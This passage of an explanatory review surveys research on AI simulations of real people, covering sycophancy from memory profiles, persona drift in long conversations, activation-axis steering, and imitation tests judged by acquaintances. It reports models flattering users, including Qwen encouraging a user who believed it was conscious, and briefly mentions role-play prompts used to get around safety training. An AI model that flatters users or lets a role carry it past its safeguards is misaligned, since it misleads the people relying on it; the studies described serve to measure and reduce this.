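Workplace clones and simulated relatives may talk to the same people repeatedly and store notes about each user. Jain and colleagues measured how such information affects ordinary assistants. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full chat history or a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from that history, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts.

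The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. In all ten conflicts, the forum's users had decided that the person asking was at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and matched the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
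|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about three quarters of cases, up from under a third. The increase is an estimate from a regression that also accounted for the student's gender and politics, so it may differ a little from the difference in raw averages. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. A developer who wants a clone to remember its users without favouring them could start by removing such an instruction.

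Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced the students' chats with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's figures are less reliable because the researchers excluded the many long-context cases in which it produced gibberish. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, hardly changed, but one model is too few to show that later models no longer have the problem.

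Mirroring followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely short explanations of policy matched their own politics, on a scale from 1 to 4. Access to the chat history made no significant difference on its own. But when the model could infer a student's politics accurately, the match was 0.25 to 0.5 points closer than when it could infer nothing. Unlike agreeing with someone, mirroring their outlook requires some idea of what it is. A simulated boss should therefore be most likely to mirror the employees who use it most, although nobody has tested this on simulations of real people.

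Giving a model information about the user doesn't always make it more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles with details such as age, job and personality. A judge model compared replies written with and without a profile, so a score of 50% would mean the profile made no difference.

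When users asked for personal advice, replies written with a profile were more emotionally validating than those written without one in 66% of comparisons, and more hedged in 70%. But they were more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so they usually challenged it more. In debates, where the model had taken a position and the user said they strongly agreed or disagreed, replies with a profile were more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent as an adviser but less so as a peer.

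If that is right, the same clone could behave differently depending on how an employee uses it. Knowing about her might make the simulated director's criticism sharper when she asks what is wrong with her plan, but make him give way when she argues with him about Lisbon. His tone would be warmer in both conversations, so she couldn't tell from it whether he was being more critical or giving way.

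The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the role, however, because the researchers treated personal questions as the adviser role and debates as the peer role, so the topics, the form of the exchange and the measures also changed. On questions of moral blame, which they also class as advice, the profile had no consistent effect on whether replies accepted the user's framing. Challenging that framing also isn't always a sign of independence. When a model has information that a user is anxious, its reply may treat anxiety as the real problem, which is closer to the stereotyping that Fu and colleagues found than to good judgement.

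After the user had disagreed, one of the models gave more open replies in 84% of comparisons when it had a profile listing only the user's age, job and similar facts. With neutral text instead of the profile, the figure was exactly 50%. In ten-round debates, a profile alone did not make that model abandon its position more often, but rebuttals based on the user's supposed personal experience did.

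### Whether people would have yielded too

A real finance director might also soften out of courtesy when an eager analyst presses him, and a simulation that softened as much would then be accurate. The experiments described so far cannot rule this out, because none put the same pressure on a real person and a simulation of that person.

Reading the replies more closely wouldn't help much. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain and colleagues (a different team from the one that collected the chat histories) had a judge model tell their warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding characters apart from the text alone. It classified about 58% of the replies correctly and recognised conflict avoidance 19% of the time. If the motives are this hard to tell apart in writing, we can't tell from a transcript whether the simulated director gave in because of the real man's good manners or the model's training.

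Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used a design that can answer the objection, at least for group pressure. In an earlier experiment, people had rated from 0 to 4 how strongly they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, then saw several other participants' opinions and could change their ratings. Proma and colleagues built digital twins of 341 of these people from their demographic details and personality scores, showed each twin the opinions its original had seen, and repeated this with 12 open models.

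They measured conformity by correlating how far a person's first rating was from the peers' average with how far the person then moved:

$$\text{social influence} = \operatorname{corr}(\bar{p} - s,\; u - s)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the peers' average rating, $s$ is the person's starting rating and $u$ is the updated one. For people, the correlation was about 0.32. It was higher for twins run on 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 with Llama 3.2 3B. Only the twins run on Qwen3 4B conformed less than people did, with a correlation close to zero. On average, twins also changed their ratings more than people did, and they were poor at predicting which individuals would change.

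In this experiment, most twins yielded more than the people they copied. That is evidence against the idea that simulations yield only because they reproduce human courtesy, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The starting rating is part of both quantities being correlated, so random changes can look like conformity. A twin that ignored its peers and chose its second rating at random could still produce a correlation of about 0.7 if the peers' averages barely varied. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers more random, although each twin could see its first rating when it chose the second. Asking the twins to rate the statements again without peer opinions would show how much of the movement was noise.

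The prompt may also have encouraged the twins to change their opinions. The instructions were to consider their neighbours' opinions and to give a reason "explaining your update", which suggests that an update was expected. The twins also had only demographic facts and five personality traits to go on, which gave them little information about how stubborn the people they simulated were. A twin built from hours of interviews might conform less.

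Most importantly for flattery, the pressure came from a group of peers rather than a user who wanted a particular answer. Participants would have disappointed nobody by keeping their ratings, so courtesy probably influenced them less than it would in a meeting. To test the simulation of the finance director, the analyst would have to make the same case for Lisbon to both the real director and the simulation, before either had heard the other's reply.

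## Experiments on long conversations

A test that scores only one reply can't show whether a model stays in role over a long conversation. Someone rehearsing a meeting may exchange thirty messages with a simulated finance director, and someone talking to a simulated parent may exchange thousands. The persona prompt usually appears only once, at the start, while the conversation after it keeps growing.

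### How fast a role fades

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied benevolence bias, made an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always sounding joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and had a short program score the new answer, for instance on how likely it was to be French. The test questions never entered the conversation, so they couldn't remind the chatbot of its instruction.

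Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, Llama 2 70B gradually followed its own instruction less and its partner's more. A gloomy simulated director might likewise pick up an enthusiastic analyst's tone, which would look like flattery even if he still opposed her plan. But only some of the 100 instructions described a character. Others specified a language, a format or a fact to remember, so the result concerns instructions in general.

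The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Before producing each new token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to one, so any weight given to later text leaves less for the opening instructions. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive half the weight after 100 more tokens and a tenth after 900 more.

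In a smaller Llama model, Li and colleagues found instead that the prompt's share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's words stay close to the prompt's range of meanings, while the other speaker's words widen that range. On this account, a user who talks at length about new topics weakens a persona more than the simulation's own long replies do.

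Attention and obedience fell together, but that doesn't prove one caused the other. To test the link, the researchers raised the prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the other weights shrink to compensate. The chatbot then followed its instruction better, which supports the hypothesis, but stronger settings also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the prompt worked better in the later rounds.

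These models are now old, but newer ones still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Four judge models, without access to the persona prompt, rated the symptoms in each block of four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last, after only 14 messages from the student. Part of the fall may be realistic, since a real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation moved on, and the study had no real students for comparison.

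### What takes the role's place

Once a role fades, the simulation could become incoherent, copy the user or return to the default persona. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations of just over 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the needy office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. Half the conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and the other half consisted of ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

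A judge model scored the characters' knowledge, style and consistency, and all three declined. The scores fell faster when users asked the character for help with tasks than when they interviewed it. This is a problem for workplace clones, because employees are more likely to ask a simulated boss for help with work than to interview him. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest declined somewhat. The conversations were well within the models' limits on text length, so the models still had access to the persona prompt.

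The models mostly reverted to their default persona and did not collapse into nonsense. Their personality scores moved away from those of the characters they were playing and toward those of the same models with no persona. By the last round, software found 41% fewer patterns of wording that distinguished the characters from the models with no persona. After 102 interview questions, one model playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about crack cocaine by calling itself a safe and helpful AI assistant.

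Users' messages came from a fixed list, so they never argued or reacted to a reply. Roles can therefore fade even when users don't pressure the model to agree. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and they averaged the personality errors over five traits, so the result doesn't show whether the characters became more agreeable. Michael Scott, for example, desperately wants his employees to like him, so a simulation of him that drifted toward a standard assistant might become less eager to please.

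The default persona also differs between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and style. By this measure, debates that began alike ended in a different place for each model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku shifted its partners strongly toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Two simulations of the same director, run on different models, could therefore start out alike and drift toward different default personas.

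A model can also stop speaking as a persona while still being able to describe it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, run on Claude Opus 4.5, which once answered its user's greeting as if Paul were someone else. The first hypothesis was that a series of automated check-in messages had weakened the persona. But the failure did not recur in 46 trials with the persona prompt present on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

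The cause was a software fault. The program sent the persona prompt when a session began but not when it resumed, although it kept the conversation history. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of 20 when the prompt was present throughout. A single automated message was enough to trigger the failure. When the session began instead with a human conversation full of references to Paul, the agent stayed in the role in all 20 trials. Restoring the prompt returned the agent to the role every time.

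Some of the agents that failed returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 agents that had lost the prompt answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept it. Most of the others said they were Claude. These counts use a scoring scheme adopted after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. The experiment covers one model, one software set-up and an invented persona, and it did not measure how much the agents agreed with the user. Still, an operator whose clone seems to have drifted should first check whether the software is still sending the persona prompt.

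### Reading a role from inside the model

Judging a role by its wording misses such silent changes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked instead at activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. After discarding answers that were out of character, they averaged the activations for each role and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

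$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

To locate a reply, the researchers average its activations and measure how far they extend along this direction. For example, suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for the assistant and (1, 2) for the roles. The axis would run along the first number. A reply at (2, 7) would have position 2, closer to the roles at 1 than to the assistant at 5. Its high second number might reflect the topic and wouldn't affect its position.

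The axis closely matches the main way in which the 275 roles differ, with reviewers and consultants near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts near the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant's end, the models more often claimed to be someone else, and Qwen 3 32B invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models had no assigned role, so they began as the default assistant. They stayed close to that persona when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about whether AI is conscious.

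The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Whether a model stays in a role may therefore depend more on what the user has just asked than on how long the conversation has lasted, although users' messages also change during a conversation. In one example, a user had Qwen play a broker of illegal information. Questions about the broker's background kept the model in the role, while requests for practical explanations brought it back toward the assistant. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused to help with a fake passport, although it had answered earlier unethical requests.

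This agrees with *Persistent Personas?*, in which models lost character faster when users asked for help with tasks. But it also means that simulations don't always drift in the same direction. A request for a budget checklist may make a simulated finance director act like an assistant, while a grieving daughter who confides in a simulation of her father may make it act less like one.

A model can still flatter its user as it drifts away from the assistant persona. In another conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was becoming conscious. The model was cautious at first, but as it drifted it told the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues describe this as sycophantic. They chose this one conversation as an illustration, so it shows that flattery can accompany this kind of drift, but not how often it does.

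They also tested a way to hold a model in place, called activation capping. It sets a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis and corrects the activations $h$ whenever they fall below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. If the minimum is 3, a position of 2 becomes 3 and a position of 4 doesn't change. With capping on several layers, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get around their safety training, and they did no worse on tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness, the capped model hedged and no longer encouraged the user's beliefs.

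When the model simulates the finance director, this remedy keeps it close to the assistant's character instead of the director's. A developer could try to hold the model at the director's own position, but that position is a single number, which isn't enough to identify a person. Lu and colleagues note, for example, that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant.

### Reminders and training

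Operators who can't alter a model's activations can remind it of the role. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with their simulated students. The first repeated the whole persona prompt, and the second was a fixed two-sentence note to remember it. For the third, another model compared the student's latest behaviour with that at the start and wrote an instruction about what had changed. The ranges in the table cover the two ways of timing the reminders.

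| Reminder | Symptom score at start | Score at end | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | none |
| Two-sentence note | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Whole persona prompt | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The reductions include only the decline after the eighth message, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Sending reminders when the score had moved by more than about four points worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. Software can detect such a change only after the drift has happened.

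The 87% probably overstates how much of the role the specific instructions preserved. The model that wrote them was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to score the outcome, so it was correcting exactly what they measured. It also aimed to match the simulation's own first few messages, so if a simulated director was too kind from the start, this method would keep him too kind.

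Training can make a model keep to a role without reminders. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and ordinary conversation partners. They did this because simulated patients with depression tended to become cheerful after a few turns of therapy, and because an earlier project had found that simulated students were easily talked into a learning style that suited the teacher. The students' behavior looks like excess agreement, although a real student might also give in.

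During training, a judge model compared each line of dialogue with the written profile and gave it 1 if the two were consistent and 0 if not. The consistency score for a conversation is the average over its lines:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the profile, $r_t$ is the simulation's line at turn $t$, $J$ is the judge's verdict and $T$ is the number of lines. Reinforcement learning then made the simulation more likely to produce lines with high rewards, given the conversation so far. Consistency rose by 58.5% for conversation partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The judge had agreed with human raters on 75% to 90% of such verdicts, depending on the role.

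A consistent simulation can still be unfaithful to the person. If the finance director's profile describes him as curt and careful with money but doesn't mention Lisbon, "Fine. Sign the lease" may pass as consistent, even if the real man would have refused. The reward also can't correct errors in the profile. If an admiring assistant wrote that the director welcomes bold ideas, training would make the simulation welcome them more reliably.

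The reward can also make a simulation too rigid. A real director might change his mind about Lisbon after seeing a cheaper lease, but a judge that has only his old opinion for comparison could mark the change as an inconsistency. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that they treat identity as static and may penalise justified changes. Their method helps keep a simulation in its role, but to reward faithfulness to the person, the judge would need evidence of how that person responds to good and bad arguments.

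### Whether a faded role flatters the user

Returning to the default persona increases flattery only if that persona agrees with the user more than the character did. As a rough model, suppose a simulation behaves partly like its original and partly like the default assistant. Its rate of agreement is then

$$a = (1-w)s + wd$$

where $s$ is the rate in character, $d$ is the default persona's rate and $w$ is how far the role has faded, from 0 to 1. The table shows three simulations that are accurate at first and then fade halfway to an assistant that approves 60% of proposals. The numbers are invented.

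| Person | Real approval rate | Simulation's rate when half faded | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict director | 10% | 35% | +25 points |
| Generous mentor | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Courtier | 95% | 77.5% | −17.5 points |

The same loss of role makes the strict director too agreeable and the courtier too critical.

The default persona is more agreeable in some models than in others. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested two of the models used for the Assistant Axis. A user stated a view on a philosophical question, and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that view. As the default assistant, Qwen 3 32B sided with the user 84% of the time and Gemma 2 27B 59.7% of the time. Random choices would match the user's view half the time. Gemma's figure may understate its sycophancy, because it strongly preferred whichever answer came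 first. The researchers showed every question in both orders, so that preference would pull its rate toward 50%.

They then pushed the models' activations from the default assistant toward a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. All three reduced agreement in both models, and the skeptic lowered Gemma's rate by 9.6 percentage points. This suggests that a simulated skeptic would start to agree more if it drifted toward the default assistant. But pushing Qwen in random directions also reduced agreement on average, so part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Pushing toward accommodating roles such as a peacekeeper did not reliably increase agreement.

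Qwen 3 32B is also the model that flattered the user who believed it was conscious. In this model, moving away from the assistant went with less agreement in one test and more flattery in another conversation. How much a simulation flatters therefore depends on which character the model moves toward and what the user is talking about, as well as on its distance from the assistant.

The effect of fading should also depend on the character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, more agreeable characters sided with users more often in 9 of the 13 models. In those models, a confrontational critic who fades into the assistant should start agreeing with users more, and the increase should be larger than for an accommodating mediator. This prediction is based on single replies, and neither study followed a character as it faded.

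The studies of long conversations, by contrast, tracked how well the model kept its role but did not measure how often the character sided with the user. Leins and colleagues mention sycophancy only as a possible reason for drift. Researchers could test the two together by bringing up the Lisbon office with the simulated director every few messages, arguing for it in some conversations and against it in others, while also testing his vocabulary and knowledge of the firm. If he began to side with the user in both kinds of conversation while he still sounded like himself, the loss of his role couldn't explain the change.

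## Tests judged by people who know the person

Researchers who score how much a simulation agrees with its user, or how well it stays in role, have to decide beforehand what to look for. Someone who knows the real person can notice mistakes that nobody planned to test for. A colleague who has sat through ten years of budget meetings with the finance director would notice if a simulation of him let a sloppy forecast pass without comment, even though no questionnaire covers that forecast.

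Acquaintances may also know things about a person that the person doesn't. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* credits the psychologist Simine Vazire with a model of this gap, which includes a "blind area" of traits that others see and the person misses. Earlier research cited in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* found that combining people's self-ratings with ratings by those close to them predicted their behaviour better than either did alone. Digital twins built from surveys copy a person's self-description, including its blind spots. If the director wrongly believes that he welcomes criticism, a twin that matches all his answers will welcome it too, and only his staff could identify the error.

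### Experts on Daniel Dennett

In an early test, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, keeping the model's first four answers to each question regardless of quality. People who knew Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five.

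Twenty-five experts on Dennett picked his own answer over machine-generated ones 51% of the time. Guessing would have scored 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. The experts would have got the same score by recognising Dennett's answer on about 39% of the questions and guessing on the rest. On two of the ten questions, they picked one particular machine answer more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants, who were asked only which answer came from a human philosopher, scored close to chance.

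The judges read finished answers and couldn't argue with Dennett or the model. The test therefore measures how hard it is to recognise a thinker from a paragraph. It doesn't show whether the model would have defended Dennett's positions against an objection, as Dennett regularly did.

### Three minutes with a friend

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, recruited 114 judges who each knew at least one of 12 individuals. Each judge chatted for three minutes with either the real individual or a language model posing as them, then said which it had been, rated from 1 to 7 how human the other party seemed, and gave a reason. Some conversations began with a general topic, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

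GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated each person using a sample of that person's chats in the prompt. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on between 500 and about 13,000 of the person's replies. Most versions could also use a memory system, which summarised years of messages and retrieved whatever seemed relevant.

| Who the judge was talking to | Judged to be the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
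|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt and memory | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompt and memory | 13% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt and memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 examples and memory | 25% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples and memory | 35% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, all examples, no memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, all examples and memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

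Even the real people convinced their acquaintances only 71% of the time, so the best imitation's 44% is closer to success than it looks.

Judges recognized the prompted models mainly by their excessive enthusiasm. In one chat, Claude described a party that the real person had skipped. It used the right abbreviations and slang, but the judge still objected that there was "way too much enthusiasm". This is the clearest complaint of excess warmth from people who could compare a simulation with the original. It concerns general kindness, since the models gushed about their own supposed lives, not the judge's opinions. Shi and colleagues don't report how often judges gave this reason.

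Llama was also tuned as an assistant before the researchers trained it on private messages, so its better results suggest that such training can replace some of the assistant's manner. But the training made the models sometimes change the subject or reverse an opinion mid-conversation, perhaps because people often write messages in response to events that the text doesn't mention.

One of these reversals did not lower the model's rating. The judge asked a fine-tuned model with memory which class it had often skipped, and it replied that it had skipped an insane number, then that it had skipped none. When the judge mentioned skipping theatre and humanities classes, the model answered "Ew theatre lol" and suggested that they take the same classes so that it would have someone to skip with. The judge gave it 7 out of 7 for humanness, citing its attitude to the humanities and its wish for company.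 The real friend might have said the same. But a reply that takes the judge's side can also make the judge less suspicious, and in that case flattery would help a simulation to pass.

Judges who often texted the person, or who had more experience with AI, were better at spotting the simulation, but even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom exchanged messages with the person. The most reliable way to catch a model was to ask about something current, such as the latest Super Bowl show or the weather where the person was. Such questions can expose a lack of current information, but they don't test whether the simulation has the person's judgment.

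### Fine-tuning for the voice, retrieval for the opinions

In *IMPersona*, adding memory to the fully trained Llama raised its rating on personal topics and lowered it on general ones. Both differences could be due to chance, but a later experiment found a similar pattern. For *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 72,000 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning about ten years, and used them to build five simulations on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One used fine-tuning, one used retrieval and one used a memory system. The other two combined fine-tuning with retrieval or with memory.

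The volunteer and the simulations answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six answers to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

The acquaintances put the real answers first more often than those of any simulation, while the strangers clearly preferred the answers of the simulation that had memory but no fine-tuning. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, found the same preference for simulated answers on a larger scale. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer audience questions as panellists on the BBC programme *Question Time*, using only the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia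 article. A representative sample of 948 British adults judged these answers more authentic than what the panellists had really said. A company that reports that the public finds its simulated celebrity convincing has probably measured how well the simulation fits the public's idea of that celebrity.

Among the simulations, the acquaintances ranked the combined methods first, fine-tuning alone second, and retrieval or memory alone last. In direct comparisons, they ranked fine-tuning with retrieval above retrieval alone 69% of the time and above fine-tuning alone 61% of the time.

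Fine-tuning probably did better on everyday chat, and retrieval on opinions, because someone's messages contain much more evidence of their voice than of their view on any one topic. Nearly every message shows how its writer spells, jokes and breaks off, so fine-tuning has thousands of examples to learn from. The writer may have mentioned city life only three or four times, which is too little to shift the model's weights much. Retrieval can still find those few messages, but the model then restates their content in its own style.

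One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities without qualification. The fine-tuned simulation said the choice was tough, saw appeal in both and asked the same question back. The simulation with memory alone leaned toward big cities but said it sometimes longed for a quiet small town. The simulation with both fine-tuning and memory answered, "Small cities are too slow for me", and the judges ranked it highest of the five.

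Guo and colleagues picked this example as an illustration, and nobody in it had an opinion to flatter. But it does show that a simulation may avoid taking a side when it can imitate a person's voice but has no record of their view. A clone fine-tuned on the finance director's emails might likewise turn a flat refusal into "could go either way tbh". Retrieval would help only if he had written about something close enough to the Lisbon office. Otherwise, the answer would reflect the model's own defaults.

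As the researchers gave their strongest simulation older messages, its wording came closer to the volunteer's until it had about eight years of messages. Beyond that, the match got slightly worse. A simulation that draws on everything a person ever wrote will include opinions they have dropped.

### The Personal Imitation Game

In both experiments, the judge compared the real person with a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues added a human imitator, so that a simulation could be compared with a friend's imitation. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats in one room with two people under the aliases X and Y. One is the target, whom the interrogator knows and who behaves naturally. The other is an impersonator who also knows the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator has to say which one is real.

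The researchers had the three discuss how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. They set a task so that nobody could settle the matter by asking a personal question, such as one about a birthday present.

Ten groups of three friends first played the game without any AI. The interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), when guessing at random would have given about 15. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average. People who know each other well evidently can't reliably recognise one another in a short text chat about an elephant, so an AI that escapes detection in the same chat hasn't passed a difficult test.

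The system then played the part of the paper's lead author. For each reply, software retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages, 39% of which he had sent. The prompt also contained his scores on a 120-question personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning.

Twenty of the author's male friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, took part. They weren't told that an AI was involved. In the first round, the system took his place while one friend tried to impersonate him and another judged. The judges picked the system as the real man in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, the system faced the author, and the judges picked the author in 13 of 20 games.

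Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time in ten games and 26% of the time in twenty. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the system would have needed to win nine of the ten games against the friends, and the author would have needed to win fifteen of the twenty against the system. The games therefore don't establish that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that he is more convincing than the system.

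The last round had other problems. The author was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each one. All the judges had already read the system's messages in the first round, and half of them had spent that round impersonating the author.

### The insult that went unanswered

The interviews after the games are more informative about flattery than the scores. During an elephant rescue, one judge called a player incompetent and got no reply, which he found suspicious because he knew the real man "would've pushed back". The surveys in the earlier studies had no item about a situation like this.

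Other friends noticed the same quality was missing, in less dramatic ways. One said the player sounded like the author, "but he'd be more proactive on things". Another thought it was busy trying to sound like him and wasn't taking part in the story. Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that the system had trouble with assertiveness and striving for achievement. The prompt included his scores on both traits, so giving the model the scores was apparently not enough to make it act accordingly.

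The system did reproduce the author's mannerisms, but it exaggerated them. Judges complained that it used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and said "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, when the author usually saves it for the end. Exaggerated mannerisms can still persuade people. Five of the seven judges who chose the system over the author said they had relied on writing style.

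Wellyanto and colleagues think their own prompt is as plausible a cause of the unanswered insult as a tuned model's reluctance to quarrel. The prompt told the model to respond "while staying on topic", and the topic was the rescue of an elephant, so a retort about one's competence would have been off topic. A model that followed this instruction strictly would look meek even if its training had left it willing to argue.

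The model didn't follow all its instructions, however. The prompt forbade repeated messages, but six participants noticed repetitive phrasing. The prompt also included the line "You are not a helpful assistant", but one judge described a last message that answered everybody at once, like "a big wrap-up paragraph". Those are an assistant's habits, so part of what the friends noticed may have been the model's default persona. The researchers also found that the personality scores mainly offset the model's "default politeness", which suggests that training was at least part of the cause. Running the same game without the line about staying on topic would have helped to separate the explanations. Nobody can now do that with this system, because the researchers destroyed the archive as promised and Google has retired the model.

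Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a current model might answer the insult or ignore it more gracefully. The tested system ignored the insult but did not agree with the judge that it was incompetent. The researchers never checked whether it adopted the judges' ideas for the rescue more readily than the author would have.

The choice of records can also change how pleasant a simulation is. An early version that drew only on the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved. Another that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. Both used the same model, but they copied how he treats different people. Similarly, a clone of a finance director built from his emails to investors might be too courteous to the analyst with the Lisbon plan because of those emails, not because of preference tuning.

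### What friends can and cannot catch

These studies copied few people. IMPersona copied 12, mostly known to computer science students in their early twenties, and the Individual Turing Test and the Personal Imitation Game copied one each. In the Personal Imitation Game, that person also designed the system, wrote the description of himself and invited his friends to be the judges. How often the games exposed the missing objections may have depended on how blunt he was, ranging from every game for a blunter man to none for a milder one.

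The tests used single answers or chats of three to ten minutes, so they can't show drift. A friend might accept a simulation for ten minutes but grow uneasy after a week, once it had repeatedly failed to disagree. Or the friend might be uneasy at first and then get used to being agreed with.

The judges also paid little attention to what the person would decide. In the all-human games, most groups went by word choice, habits of spelling and punctuation, sociability and diligence. They seldom mentioned values or preferences, and rescuing an elephant gave them little reason to, since nobody's money, work or politics was at stake. A simulated finance director could pass such a game just by writing in the real director's clipped sentences, and still approve the lease even if the real director would refuse it.

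Employees who practise on a clone are less likely than these judges to notice when it fails to push back as the real person would. They know it is a machine and want its opinion of their slides, so they aren't trying to tell it apart from the person. The judges were trying to, and even then the clearest sign that a clone wasn't pushing back came from a remark one judge happened to make. A judge can notice that an objection is missing only if the conversation includes something the real person would have objected to. Most of these conversations were about cranes, brakes and bomb-disposal robots, which probably gave the person little to object to.

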